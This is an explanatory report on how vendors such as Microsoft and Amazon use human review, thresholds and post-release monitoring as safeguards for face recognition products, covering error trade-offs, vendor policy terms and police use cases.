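# Human review and post-release monitoring as safeguards for facial analysis products

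## Facial analysis products, human review and monitoring: the basics

Facial analysis products are computer programs that find, compare or classify faces in photographs and video. Banks use them to open accounts, and police forces use them to look for suspects. Some of the programs' mistakes cause people to lose money or their liberty, so the companies involved often promise two safeguards: human review, in which a person checks the software's results, and post-release monitoring, in which someone keeps measuring its performance after customers start using it. The vendor, which supplies the product, and the deployer, which uses it on people, usually share this work.

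### Types of facial analysis

Face detection locates the faces in a picture but does not identify them. A phone camera does this when it focuses on the person in front of it. The other functions generally start with detection, because software has to locate a face before it can do anything else with it.

Verification compares one face image with one reference image to decide whether they show the same person. A banking app does this when it checks a new customer's selfie against the photo on an identity card. Identification searches for one face among many stored faces, as when a camera at an office door compares the person entering with everyone who has permission to enter. Engineers call verification "one-to-one" and identification "one-to-many", and "face recognition" covers both.

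Attribute estimation assigns a property, such as an age or an emotion, to a face. A website might estimate from a selfie whether a visitor is old enough to buy alcohol, and an advertising researcher might run emotion software on video of an audience to see how people reacted to a joke. A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera rather than a printed photo, a screen or a mask. Banks run it alongside verification to stop thieves from using a picture of the account holder.

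People often confuse these functions, but error rates for one do not apply to another. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) cites "Gender Shades", a 2018 study that found error rates of up to 35% for women with dark skin in products that classify faces as male or female. Many readers took this as a finding about face recognition, which works differently. With cooperative subjects, current recognition software fails to match two photos of the same person less than 1% of the time. Demographic differences are a larger problem when the software wrongly matches photos of different people. The rate of these errors for one group can be ten, a hundred or even a thousand times the rate for another.

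### From photograph to reported match

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it performs a verification. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses phone unlocking to show the steps. When the owner sets up the phone, it takes several pictures of their face. The software uses these pictures to compute a template, a list of numbers that summarises the face, and the phone stores it.

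At each later attempt, the camera takes a new picture. The software detects the face, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a small square, often only 112 pixels on a side. A neural network then turns the square into a new template. The developer has trained this network on many labelled photographs so that templates lie close together if they come from the same person and far apart otherwise. A short piece of code measures the distance or angle between the new template and the stored one and converts it into a similarity score, which expresses how alike the two faces are. If the score is above a preset threshold, the software reports a match and the phone unlocks.

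Shrinking a face image to 112 pixels removes skin pores, individual hairs, and many of the small scars and moles that an examiner can use to tell identical twins apart. A human reviewer who has the original photographs may therefore have evidence that the software never used.

A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two pictures show the same person, as Microsoft warns in the documentation for its Face service. This is partly because each developer chooses its own scale. The National Academies list products whose scores run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3, and no standard governs what the values mean. A developer could square every score, turning 0.9 into 0.81, and the software would still rank every pair of faces in the same order.

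The other reason is that the chance of a correct match depends on who is likely to be in front of the camera. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a product gives a score of about 0.9 to 2% of same-person comparisons and to 0.02% of different-person comparisons. At an office door, 99 out of 100 people who present a staff card own it. In 10,000 checks, the 9,900 owners produce 198 scores of about 0.9 and the 100 impostors produce 0.02 such scores on average, so a score of 0.9 almost certainly means a true match. If the product instead compares one face with 10,000 stored faces, only one of which is the right person's, the right face produces 0.02 such scores on average and the 9,999 wrong ones produce about 2, so a score of 0.9 has roughly a 1% chance of being correct.

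Low scores need care too. A blurred photo of the right person can score as low as a sharp photo of a stranger.

### Choosing a threshold

Two kinds of error follow from any threshold. A false match is a reported match between images of two different people, and the false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that end this way. A false non-match is a failure to report a match between two images of the same person, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that end that way. To measure both, testers run the software on pairs whose identities they already know and count the errors at each threshold. Here is an invented test with 1,000 comparisons of each sort:

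| Threshold | False matches (of 1,000) | False match rate | False non-matches (of 1,000) | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 5% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1% | 20 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.1% | 80 | 8% |

The software is the same in every row. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 prevents 49 false matches but adds 75 false non-matches, and whether that is better depends on the harm each error does. A phone owner whom the software rejects can type a passcode, so a strict setting does little harm. NIST suggests that one false match in 10,000 attempts might be acceptable for a phone, but that the same rate at a busy airport could cause many disruptions a day.

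Identification has the same trade-off, though testers count errors per search instead of per comparison. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested software that compares faces in a street camera feed with a police watchlist, the stored faces of people officers are looking for. The test used video of 401 recruited people walking past the cameras about 4,000 times in all. The laboratory ran the video once with the recruits' photos on the watchlist and once without. With 180,000 other faces on the list, raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cut false alerts from 48 to 2, but it also cut the share of walks in which the software correctly recognised a listed person from 93.8% to 86.7%.

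Forty-eight false alerts in 4,000 walks is 1.2% of searches. Each search involved 180,000 stored faces, so there was roughly one false match per 15 million comparisons, which would be an excellent rate for unlocking a phone. The number of false alerts grows with the size of the watchlist, and the laboratory expects a list one-tenth the size to produce about one-tenth as many.

Many identification systems return a candidate list, a set of possible matches for a person to examine. The list depends on how many of the top matches the system is set to return and on the threshold, the minimum score a face needs to be included (National Physical Laboratory, 2025). Criminal investigators typically set no threshold, according to the National Academies. The software then returns the most similar faces in the database, perhaps 50 of them, even if the person in the photo is not in the database. When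 that happens, every face on the list is wrong, and only the person reviewing it can prevent a false match.

Deployers can change these settings, and do so for reasons besides accuracy. To reduce bias, Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for police searches, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The two percentages don't measure how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person.

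### Human review and its near relations

Human review means that a person, the reviewer, examines a system's result before anyone acts on it and can reject it. Checking a match after the arrest does not count, nor does a check by someone who has to approve every result. The UK Home Office makes a promise of this kind about its new national police search service. It says the algorithm will make no decisions, and specially trained operators will make their own based on its suggestions.

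"Human in the loop" is another name for the same arrangement, but many writers use it more broadly. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute use it to cover oversight, intervention and collaboration at strategic points in an automated process. This includes two roles that protect people in different ways than a reviewer does. An airport with automated passport gates shows the difference.

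If an officer compares the traveller's face with the passport photo each time the software reports a match, and the gate stays shut until she agrees, she is a reviewer. If the gates instead open by themselves while she watches eight of them from a desk and steps in when something looks wrong, she is a supervisor. Most matches then take effect without her comparing the faces, and she catches only what she happens to notice. These terms are also used loosely. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) calls the reviewer's role "supervisory" even when the person checks the software's individual match decisions.

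In a third arrangement, the officer sees only the travellers whom the gate has refused. This fallback is useful because a false non-match could otherwise leave a legitimate traveller stranded. But the officer never sees an impostor whom the gate accepts, so a deployer can staff the fallback generously and still have nobody checking for false matches. Company documents can easily blur the distinction between a fallback and human review of the system's results. Microsoft, for example, mentions the two together when it advises against using its Face service where "a human in the loop or secondary verification method" is unavailable.

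Human reviewers who see only the matches the software reports cannot correct the ones it misses. In a police search, if the right face is missing from the candidate list, the best a reviewer can do is reject everyone on it.

### Monitoring after release

Post-release monitoring means continuing to measure a product's inputs, errors, uses and effects once it is in use. A company that properly monitored its office-door cameras would track how dark the pictures were, how often the system refused staff entry, whether managers had begun using the entry log to check attendance, and which employees were repeatedly locked out.

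Testing before release measures only how well the product performs on a chosen set of images at chosen settings. Its great advantage is that testers know the correct answers. During filming for the National Physical Laboratory's test, each recruit wore a barcoded badge, which staff scanned on every walk. The weakness is that conditions change. At the same threshold, the software recognised listed people on 84% of walks on Oxford Street on 7 July and on 93% at Piccadilly Circus three weeks later. The demographic mix of the recruits also differed from day to day, so street conditions may not explain the whole gap. All five days of filming were bright and sunny, so the test did not measure performance in rain or after dark.

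That test also covered only the software, not any corrections by the operators who check its alerts. A deployer that relies on human review needs evidence about those operators too, which a laboratory score for the algorithm does not provide.

Methods for monitoring are much less settled than methods for testing. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI systems in use, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. NIST sorts monitoring into six categories. The closest to ordinary product testing is functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended. A company that promises "monitoring" can therefore mean anything from checking that the servers are running to regularly counting false matches.

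### Why the two safeguards go together

Human review is meant to catch individual errors, and monitoring is meant to catch patterns of error. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, at threshold 45 and with the full watchlist, the software raised false alerts on 5% of walks by Black women and on none by White women. A reviewer who received one of those alerts would see two similar faces and might well reject the match, but she could not tell from the two pictures how the alerts were distributed across groups. Someone with the totals could see the difference and raise the threshold or stop using the product, but that would be too late for a woman whom an officer had already stopped. Monitoring also requires enough errors to show a pattern. At threshold 55 there were seven false alerts, involving only three people, and the laboratory could not distinguish the differences between groups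 from chance.

Human review relies on reviewers being able to see the software's errors. There is reason to doubt this, because the software reports pairs of faces that are similar, and the false matches that survive a strict threshold tend to be the closest lookalikes. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained reviewers accepted about one in five false matches at the strictest settings.

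Monitoring depends on someone learning which results were wrong. An employee wrongly refused at the door will complain within minutes, but an impostor who gets in has every reason to keep quiet. The recordings in the National Physical Laboratory's test also contained an estimated 132,000 ordinary passers-by. The laboratory held no identifying data on them and discarded their alerts from the analysis. On a normal day, a police force has results only from such passers-by. Officers may discover that an alert was false by stopping the person and checking their identity, but they will not ordinarily learn that a wanted person walked past without triggering an alert.

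## What Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and Face service terms require

Microsoft's rules for human review and monitoring appear in its Responsible AI Standard and in separate documents for Face, its cloud service for detecting and comparing faces. The Standard sets out what Microsoft's product teams must do before and after they release an AI system, while the Face documents set out who may use the service and how. The Standard is more detailed, but some of its requirements are narrower when a customer builds the screen the reviewer uses, as Face customers normally do.

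### The public text of the Standard

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* has 17 goals under six headings, including accountability, transparency and fairness. Most goals have numbered requirements. For example, A5.4 is the fourth requirement of the fifth accountability goal. Microsoft released the Standard in June 2022, though AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, dates its unofficial copy to June 2024. The Standard mentions face recognition only once, in an example about image resolution, so only its general rules apply to faces.

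The Responsible AI Standard binds Microsoft's teams, not the bank or airport that buys the product. Before development starts, a team completes an Impact Assessment, a form about whom the system could affect and how, and named reviewers must approve it. If the system falls into a category called Sensitive Uses, the team also reports it to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which can add requirements. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists three triggers for reporting: a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. Many uses of face recognition could meet the first or the third.

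The team then writes its Responsible Release Criteria, which are the pass marks for its own tests. The Standard requires teams to publish some results for customers, but it does not require them to publish the Impact Assessment.

### Testing whether people can oversee the system

Goal A5 covers human oversight and applies to every AI system Microsoft makes. Under the Standard, a team starts by naming the people who will operate, oversee and control the system once it is in use. It then works out which screens, alerts, reports and training materials they need. Those people must be able to understand five things:

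- what the system is for
- how to operate it
- how to interpret its behaviour
- when and how to override or interrupt it
- how to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

The team must then define how it will test whether people can carry out each oversight task "in realistic conditions of system use", and run that test on a version close to release. Microsoft recommends that user researchers design the test.

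If Microsoft sold a complete product in which bank staff check selfie matches before opening accounts, a test in the spirit of A5 would give ordinary staff a normal day's queue with some known false matches mixed in, and count how many of those they reject. The test would need to show that staff know when to press the "reject" button, not just that the button works.

If a system does not meet its test criteria, A5.7 requires the team to consult the reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it. A5.7 sets no deadline for closing the gap and does not explicitly require the team to delay the release.

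Goal T1 overlaps with A5 but concerns understanding more than control. It applies when a system's output is meant to inform decisions by or about people, which includes most face matching. The team must design the system so that both the people who make the decisions and the people they decide about can interpret its results. It must also document how the design discourages automation bias and test whether both groups interpret the results "reasonably well". A guard who knows how to keep the door shut but mistakes a similarity score for the chance of a match would fail a T1 test.

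The two goals also have different requirements after release. T1's tests are tagged "Ongoing Evaluation Checkpoint", which means teams must keep repeating them. In AGORA's copy, the A5 test has no such tag. Microsoft's teams therefore have to keep checking that people understand the output, but they need to test only once whether those people can override it. This is a gap because the conditions of review change. A bank employee who handled 50 matches a day during the test may be handling 500 a day a year later, with the same screen and the same training.

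### Planning for failures and watching for them

Goal RS2 covers failures a team can predict. The Standard requires the team to list them, including false positives and false negatives, and to describe how each would affect people in each intended use. Where possible, the team must design the system to prevent the failure. If it can't, it must build a fallback and estimate how long the fallback takes to start and use. It must also train the people who oversee the system to deal with the failure.

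RS2 also requires a plan for failures the team did not foresee. The plan covers how to return the whole system to an earlier version, switch off individual features, release an updated model, and notify customers. For the first three, the team has to record how long the change would take to reach every place where the system runs. For example, an update to a face-matching model might raise the scores of different-person pairs, so that customers' existing thresholds let through more false matches. A few impostors might benefit if restoring the old model takes an hour, but if it takes three weeks, customers need a warning and a new threshold in the meantime.

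Goal RS3 covers monitoring. A team must first list its monitoring methods, which must include data and alerts from the system itself, a way for customers to report failures, and a way for the general public to give feedback. Public feedback matters for face recognition because the person harmed by a false match is often not a customer of any company involved. For example, a man mistaken for a thief by a shop's cameras has no account with the vendor and may not know its name.

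Each monitoring channel then needs a written procedure. It must cover how staff will reproduce failures, which events they will monitor, how they will choose what to review first, how often they will review it, and how quickly they will respond. It must also state when serious problems go to the Office of Responsible AI and what customer service staff should do with a complaint. The list is useful for any organisation that has promised monitoring, because an inbox that nobody is required to read would meet almost none of these requirements.

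When a repeated evaluation shows that the system no longer meets a target, RS3 also requires the team to develop and carry out a plan to close the gap. When customers want to use the system in a new way, the team must decide whether to support that use, and must evaluate the system again before adding the new use to the documentation.

The strongest duty applies when evidence refutes a claim that the system is fit for one of its intended uses. RS3.7 then requires the team to either remove the use from its customer materials and warn current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. In every case, the team must publish corrected documentation. Only discontinuing the system necessarily stops customers from using it. If the team chooses to remove the use from its materials and warn customers, the Standard does not prevent a customer from ignoring the warning and carrying on as before.

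### What the Standard leaves to each team

The Standard contains many duties but almost no numbers. Microsoft leaves each team to choose and document an acceptable error rate, how long a reviewer should have for each decision, and how often to measure errors after release.

| Subject | What a team must do | What the team decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (RS1) | Document acceptable error rates and the conditions in which they apply, then test | The rates |
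| Oversight (A5) | Test before release whether people can oversee the system | The pass mark, the number of people tested, the time they get per decision |
| Understanding (T1) | Test whether people can interpret the output, and repeat the test | The pass mark and the interval between tests |
| Failures (RS2) | Provide fallbacks and a way to undo changes, with estimated times | How long is too long |
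| Monitoring (RS3) | List the methods and write a procedure for each | Which events to monitor, how often to review them, how fast to respond |

At least once a year, teams must update the Impact Assessment, check the system against the lists of Sensitive and Restricted Uses, and review their customer documentation. There is no similar minimum frequency for measuring errors.

Fairness goal F1 works the same way. It leaves each team to set a minimum level of performance for every demographic group and a maximum gap between groups. If the system misses these targets, the team must reconsider its design. It must then document any "justifiable factors" behind the gaps that remain, and tell customers about them. Had Microsoft made the police software that the National Physical Laboratory tested, the team would have had to compare the gap in false alerts between Black and White women with its own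 limit, and disclose the gap if it exceeded that limit.

Leaving the numbers out makes sense because the Standard covers speech recognition, translation and much else besides faces, so a single figure would be too strict for some products and too lax for others. But it means an outsider learns very little from a team's claim that it complies with the Standard. Two teams could both comply, one with a limit of one false match per thousand comparisons and the other with one per million. To judge either team, a buyer would need the figures it chose, its test results, and any plans it wrote for managing gaps.

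If Microsoft is not responsible for the user interface, A5.3 allows it to give guidance on human oversight to whoever is, instead of designing the oversight features itself. Similarly, if Microsoft is not responsible for the oversight, A5.4 allows it to advise the responsible company on how to evaluate it. These limits matter more for Face than for most products because Face is a set of functions that developers call from their own software. Microsoft's model returns a score, and the customer builds the reviewer's screen, hires the reviewer and decides how much time she gets. Microsoft can therefore meet most of A5's requirements by advising its customers.

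T1 is stricter on this point, on paper. Its design requirement makes some allowance for interfaces that Microsoft doesn't control, but its testing requirement doesn't. Read literally, Microsoft has to test whether the people who act on Face results can interpret them, even when they work for a customer. Microsoft's *Guidance for integration and responsible use of Face* draws on the company's user research into building access, but gives no figures on how well guards or receptionists interpreted matches.

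### Who may use the Face service

Microsoft controls Face most firmly by restricting who can use it. Face recognition is a "Limited Access" service, so customers must apply and state their intended use. According to Microsoft's Transparency Note, a public description of the service and its limits, only partners and customers whose accounts the company manages can get access, and only for approved uses. Without registering, customers can still detect faces, blur them, and estimate attributes such as the direction a head is facing. Microsoft has retired the general-purpose features that classified emotion, gender and age.

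The commercial list has six entries:

- checking that a live person is present
- verifying someone's identity, for instance when they open an account
- letting people into buildings without a card
- personalising shared devices
- finding duplicate or blocked users
- searching film and television archives for a face.

The list of permitted uses is partly different for public bodies. It adds emergencies with a risk of death or serious injury, humanitarian work, and searches for missing people. Officials may also use face identification to prosecute or defend a suspect, but only if the suspect is an adult whom police have already apprehended, the country has a fair and independent judiciary, and a government authority has specifically authorised the use.

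Microsoft announced in June 2020 that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had strong regulation grounded in human rights. The Transparency Note still includes this ban, which covers police departments and anyone who uses the service on their behalf. Every customer must accept it when setting up Face. Separately, Microsoft bars police forces worldwide from using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body and dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

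The US ban refers in one place to "a police department" and in another to state or local police, but does not name federal agencies. A federal agency would still need an approved use, which narrows this gap. Searching a database for an unknown suspect is not an approved use in any country. The closest approved uses are for emergencies and for identifying victims or missing people.

In that case Microsoft refuses the use instead of relying on human review. Refusal is more dependable than a reviewer, who might accept a false match, but it works only if customers keep to the uses they applied for. The Transparency Note explains how to apply but not how Microsoft checks what customers do afterwards.

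### "Constant human oversight" and the unattended door

Microsoft also gives customers who get access advice on human review, parts of which are hard to reconcile. In its integration guidance as of July 2025, Microsoft tells customers to ensure "constant human oversight of facial recognition results", keep people in the decision-making, and make real-time human intervention possible so that someone can prevent harm when the system performs badly.

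The condition in Microsoft's Transparency Note is weaker because a customer can meet it with a "secondary verification method" instead of a human in the loop. The only reason Microsoft gives for the condition is that false negatives could deny people essential services. It does not mention false matches there.

The approved uses include touchless entry to offices, airports, stadiums and hospitals. The door usually opens without anyone checking the software's match first. If "constant human oversight" means a person checks every result before it takes effect, this approved use breaks Microsoft's own guidance.

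Microsoft seems to mean something looser, judging by its guidance on touchless entry. It advises customers to train security and reception staff for their particular roles, prepare them to answer questions and handle system failures, and ask them regularly about the system's performance. It does not suggest that staff compare faces. It even recommends putting the cameras on automatic doors, for accessibility and hygiene.

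Under the looser reading, a guard who supervises the entrance or a receptionist who provides the fallback would count as oversight. Having either one would remove the contradiction, though neither role is human review.

An example with invented figures shows how much this leaves out. An office has 2,000 enrolled staff, who make a total of 4,000 entries a day. The camera wrongly refuses 1% of these, so 40 people a day go to the reception desk, where someone checks their cards and lets them in. Strangers try the door 50 times a month, and each attempt has a 2% chance of matching one of the 2,000 stored faces. On average, one stranger a month gets in without stopping at reception. To have a chance of catching that stranger, someone would need to compare faces for all 4,000 daily entries, which would take about 11 hours a day at ten seconds each.

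Requiring everyone to show a staff card as well as their face would satisfy the words "secondary verification method" without involving a person. It would also stop most accidental false matches, because a stranger who resembled an employee would still need a card. But Microsoft describes the secondary method as something a user can turn to if the technology fails. If only employees the system rejects have to show a card, a stranger it mistakes for an employee can still get in.

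It is also unclear how far any of this advice binds a customer. Customers setting up Face must confirm that they have reviewed "the Responsible AI documentation" and will use the service in accordance with it, which sounds like a contractual duty. But Microsoft labels the integration guidance as informational, and its instruction on human oversight begins by calling it a "pattern area to explore". In the Transparency Note, Microsoft prohibits some uses, advises customers to "avoid" others, and asks them to "carefully consider" a third group. The condition about a human in the loop appears under the uses to avoid, not the prohibited ones. It would be hard to show from these documents alone that a customer with an unattended door had broken its agreement.

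Therefore, a deployer's statement that it "follows Microsoft's guidance" does not prove that anyone reviews its matches. An auditor would need to find out who sees accepted matches, whether they see them before the door opens, and what they can do to keep it closed.

The guidance is more concrete about monitoring. Microsoft advises customers to test the service with real-life conditions and data, and to give affected people ways to report problems, such as an email address, an anonymous feedback box or a knowledgeable person in the lobby. It also recommends continuing to evaluate and support the people who judge whether the output is correct. The Transparency Note warns that Microsoft has not heavily tested Face on people under 18 or over 65, so a school or care home should thoroughly measure the error rates for itself. Like the Standard, the guidance sets no target rates or intervals, so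 customers have to choose them, though they may know far less about face recognition than Microsoft does.

### The 2026 rewrite

In its 2026 report, Microsoft describes a "re-engineered" Standard that replaces the structure of version 2 with two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, with separate requirements for models, platform services that other developers build on, and finished applications. The Deployer Chapter, which is new to the Standard, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft's employees use or that Microsoft deploys on its own websites and in its products.

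"Deployer" here means Microsoft itself. A bank that runs Face on its customers is a deployer in the ordinary sense, but the new chapter does not apply to it.

In the Developer Chapter, "core requirements" apply to every technology of a given type, and "scenario requirements" apply only in particular circumstances. The scenarios Microsoft names are the most advanced AI models, AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, and sensitive conversations with chatbots. The company expects to update the requirements regularly. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the rewrite, and Microsoft compared it with more than 100 existing and proposed laws.

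The Deployer Chapter keeps some of the ideas in A5 and RS3. Microsoft's summary includes training for the people who supervise an application, the ability to override or halt it, and safeguards against relying on it too much. After launch, teams must monitor the application through methods such as logs and user feedback, and document a plan for responding to incidents. Microsoft does not explain the details that matter most for Face: whether the new Standard keeps the A5 test of oversight in realistic conditions, whether teams now have to repeat that test after release, and whether guidance is still enough when a customer controls the interface.

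The report contains almost nothing about faces. It lists "biometric identification" among the areas that regulators may treat as high-risk, and gives cameras in public spaces as an example of a Sensitive Use that could restrict the right to assemble. An endnote links to the list of government uses in the Face Transparency Note. Microsoft reports more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, but not how many involved face recognition. Its account of monitoring mostly concerns chatbots, agents and security flaws. The report gives no error rates for Face, no count of customers Microsoft turned away, and no example of a face-matching use that Microsoft withdrew because of what monitoring found. Microsoft may well have such records that it left out of the report.

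Microsoft describes human review in detail for a different product, Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and manage a calendar. According to the report, Cowork needs the user's explicit approval before any action that sends or changes content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. The Face documents contain no equally specific rule about opening a door or a bank account.

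Microsoft announced the report in a September 2026 blog post, *Responsible AI in 2026*, which summarises the new structure and does not mention faces. Neither publication includes the new requirements, and the report does not link to them. Unless Microsoft has released them elsewhere, version 2 is the latest text of the Standard that outsiders can check. A buyer told in late 2026 that a product "meets Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard" should therefore ask which version it meets and, if it is the new one, ask to see the requirements on oversight and monitoring.

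## What other vendors and the law require

Amazon sells Rekognition, a cloud service that compares faces much as Microsoft's Face does. Amazon contractually requires human review in some criminal investigations but mostly just advises other customers. The other vendors considered here publish less detailed rules. Laws in Europe and some US states go further because they also bind the organisations that use the software.

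### Amazon's thresholds

Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score from 0 to 100. In its service card for face matching, a public description of the version current in October 2024, AWS (Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division) explains that Rekognition does not decide whether two faces match. The customer does, using a threshold, a person's judgement or both. Amazon gives several thresholds, depending on the use and the document:

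- 70, in most of the code samples in AWS's *Comparing faces in images*, a page of the developer guide
- 80, the default, which is also the service card's example for photo and video collections
- 95, the service card's example for verifying identity
- 99, the recommendation in AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* for uses that need highly accurate matches, including police work.

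A developer who copies sample code without changing the threshold could check customers' identities at a lower one than Amazon suggests for holiday photos.

One of the samples, written for version 2 of Amazon's Java toolkit, has a more serious flaw. It displays a message that a face "matches with" a percentage of confidence, but the percentage is the confidence score for detecting a face in the picture. Two strangers with a similarity score of 71 could appear on a reviewer's screen as a match with 99.9% confidence.

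AWS advises customers to choose a threshold by testing labelled pairs of images like the ones they will use. The service card also reports a test by iBeta, an outside laboratory, on six groups defined by skin tone and gender. At a threshold of 95, the highest false match rate for any group was about 1.2 per million comparisons, and the highest false non-match rate about 2.8 per 10,000. These are very good results, but the images were sharp and well lit, with nothing covering the face. AWS expects error rates to differ between a doorway camera and a phone.

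AWS suggests that customers "consider periodically retesting" Rekognition, because changes in their images or in the service could affect the results. It also recommends checking a random sample of incoming images against the customer's rules on image quality. AWS gives no interval for either check, and it leaves the retesting to the customer even when AWS has changed the service.

### When Amazon asks for human review

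The developer guide recommends that a person review and validate a result before anyone acts on it if the decision affects someone's rights, privacy or access to services. The service card calls for human review in high-risk or sensitive uses "where appropriate", but doesn't specify when review is appropriate.

Amazon's *Facts* page, by contrast, states that many uses don't need human review, and gives the example of an employee who presents a badge as well as a face that scores at least 99. It also praises Aella Credit, a West African lender, for verifying customers' identities "without any human intervention". A bank account is a service, so the developer guide would recommend human review there. A deployer could cite either document to support its own arrangement.

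The *Facts* page relies on human judgement in policing, but it also says that face recognition software can outperform people. These positions are compatible if the reviewer does more than compare two faces. A detective can check whether the suspect was in prison on the day of the crime, which the software cannot do. But if she only looks at the same two photographs, Amazon's claim gives little reason to expect her to correct the software's mistakes.

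### Rules for police and the moratorium

Amazon's contract sets rules for law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition. When the system helps identify someone, section 50.8 of the AWS service terms dated May 2026 requires an "appropriately trained person" to make any decision that could affect that individual's civil liberties. The trained person must examine the identification evidence independently. Agencies must train staff to operate the system and interpret its results, and must publish a description of how they use face recognition and what safeguards they have. Except in emergencies, they also need an independent review, such as a court order, before using Rekognition for sustained surveillance of a specific person.

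These terms would rule out an arrest by an officer who simply trusted the score. But they set no minimum threshold, so the 99% threshold is only a recommendation, and they don't require agencies to measure how often their reviewers accept false matches.

Most police departments cannot currently rely on these terms because section 50.9 bars them from using face comparison in criminal investigations. Amazon announced this moratorium in June 2020, saying one year might give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules. Fortune (2020) reported that the announcement came days after IBM said it would stop selling face recognition. The May 2026 terms still include the moratorium and give no end date.

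The moratorium is narrow. It does not cover searches for missing persons, and it refers to "police departments". The review requirements apply to "Law Enforcement Agencies", which AWS defines more broadly, so a prosecutor's office could plausibly fall outside the ban and still have to meet them. When the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, an Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the service had many functions unrelated to faces and that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation. As of July 2026, Amazon's developer guide still listed "public safety" among the uses of face comparison.

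Outsiders have few ways to check whether Amazon enforces the ban. In its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders, Amazon said it would suspend or end a customer's access if it determined that the customer was breaking its terms. The company also invites the public to report abuse. A former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a UK lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition's face recognition to British police despite the moratorium. Amazon denies this, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

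### The congressional test and the Oregon sheriff

Amazon's 99% recommendation became prominent after a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US campaign group. In July 2018, the ACLU used Rekognition at its default threshold of 80% to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. An independent expert verified the test, and the ACLU published the result in a post titled *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*.

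The ACLU compared each politician with 25,000 people, for a total of about 13.4 million comparisons. The 28 false matches amount to roughly one per 480,000 comparisons, but because each politician was compared with so many people, about 5% of them were falsely matched.

Amazon objected to the 80% confidence threshold. A spokesperson said it was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that police should use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). On the same day, Matt Wood, an AWS manager, recommended 99% in a blog post. Amazon also said, in a reply published in part by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that police almost always used the software to narrow the field for human reviewers.

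Amazon also repeated the test at 99% with a larger set of faces and reported no false matches. This supports Amazon's point about the threshold, but counting only false matches doesn't show how many true matches are lost at the higher threshold. Route Fifty also reported that Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist who tests face recognition, thinks a lower threshold can work if staff verify the results.

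Six months later, Amazon's advice conflicted with its support for a customer. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used Rekognition to compare suspects' photos with mugshots, and it told the news site Gizmodo that it did not use a threshold. Its system showed officers the five most similar faces, however low their scores. According to *About-Face*, an analysis by the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), Amazon had said again two days before Gizmodo's report that police should use a 99% threshold to identify persons of interest. Amazon had also helped the sheriff's office design the way it used the system.

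Wood defended the office, saying that officers reviewed every lead and that people did all the investigating. Another Amazon spokesman spoke positively of police who accepted lower confidence to get more leads. Amazon then returned to a 99% confidence threshold in policy proposals that also called for human review of police matches, according to ITPro's *Amazon outlines regulatory framework for facial recognition*.

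Wood's argument depends on how reliably reviewers reject wrong faces, because a list with no threshold contains far more of them. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the office runs 1,000 searches and the right person is missing from the database in 500 of them. Those 500 searches produce 2,500 faces, all wrong. Reviewers who reject 98% of them would still send detectives after 50 innocent people. A threshold of 99 would remove most of those faces before anyone saw them, though it would also remove some correct ones in the other searches.

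Amazon knew this sheriff's office well and publicly defended its setup, so there is little reason to think Amazon enforced the 99% threshold elsewhere. Still, one case isn't enough to tell how many police customers ignored the advice. In testimony to Congress, the ACLU (2019) accused Amazon and Microsoft of selling to police without enforcing sufficient safeguards.

Enforcement would be difficult even for a willing vendor. A customer's software either sends Rekognition a threshold with each comparison request or relies on the default, so Amazon could refuse low values from police accounts. But that could also block a careful customer that requests every match above 70 and discards those below 99 in its own software. Amazon has even less information about human review, because a request looks the same whether a trained examiner, a patrol officer or nobody checks the result. To enforce a review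 requirement, a vendor would need to inspect the customer's records or build the review interface itself.

In early 2020, before the moratorium, Amazon added requirements for police to its legal terms. Amazon could then act under the contract against an agency that skipped human review, but a sheriff's office that used no threshold could still comply with the terms.

### Other vendors' rules

Clearview AI collects photographs from public websites and sells searches of them, mainly to police. Its search results carry a disclaimer that a match is not definitive and that officers should verify the person's identity through further research. This is useful because officers then need evidence beyond the two pictures. They must also enter a case number and type of crime for each search, and an administrator at their agency can audit the search history. An audit can uncover personal misuse, such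 as an officer looking up a neighbour, but it can't identify which matches were wrong.

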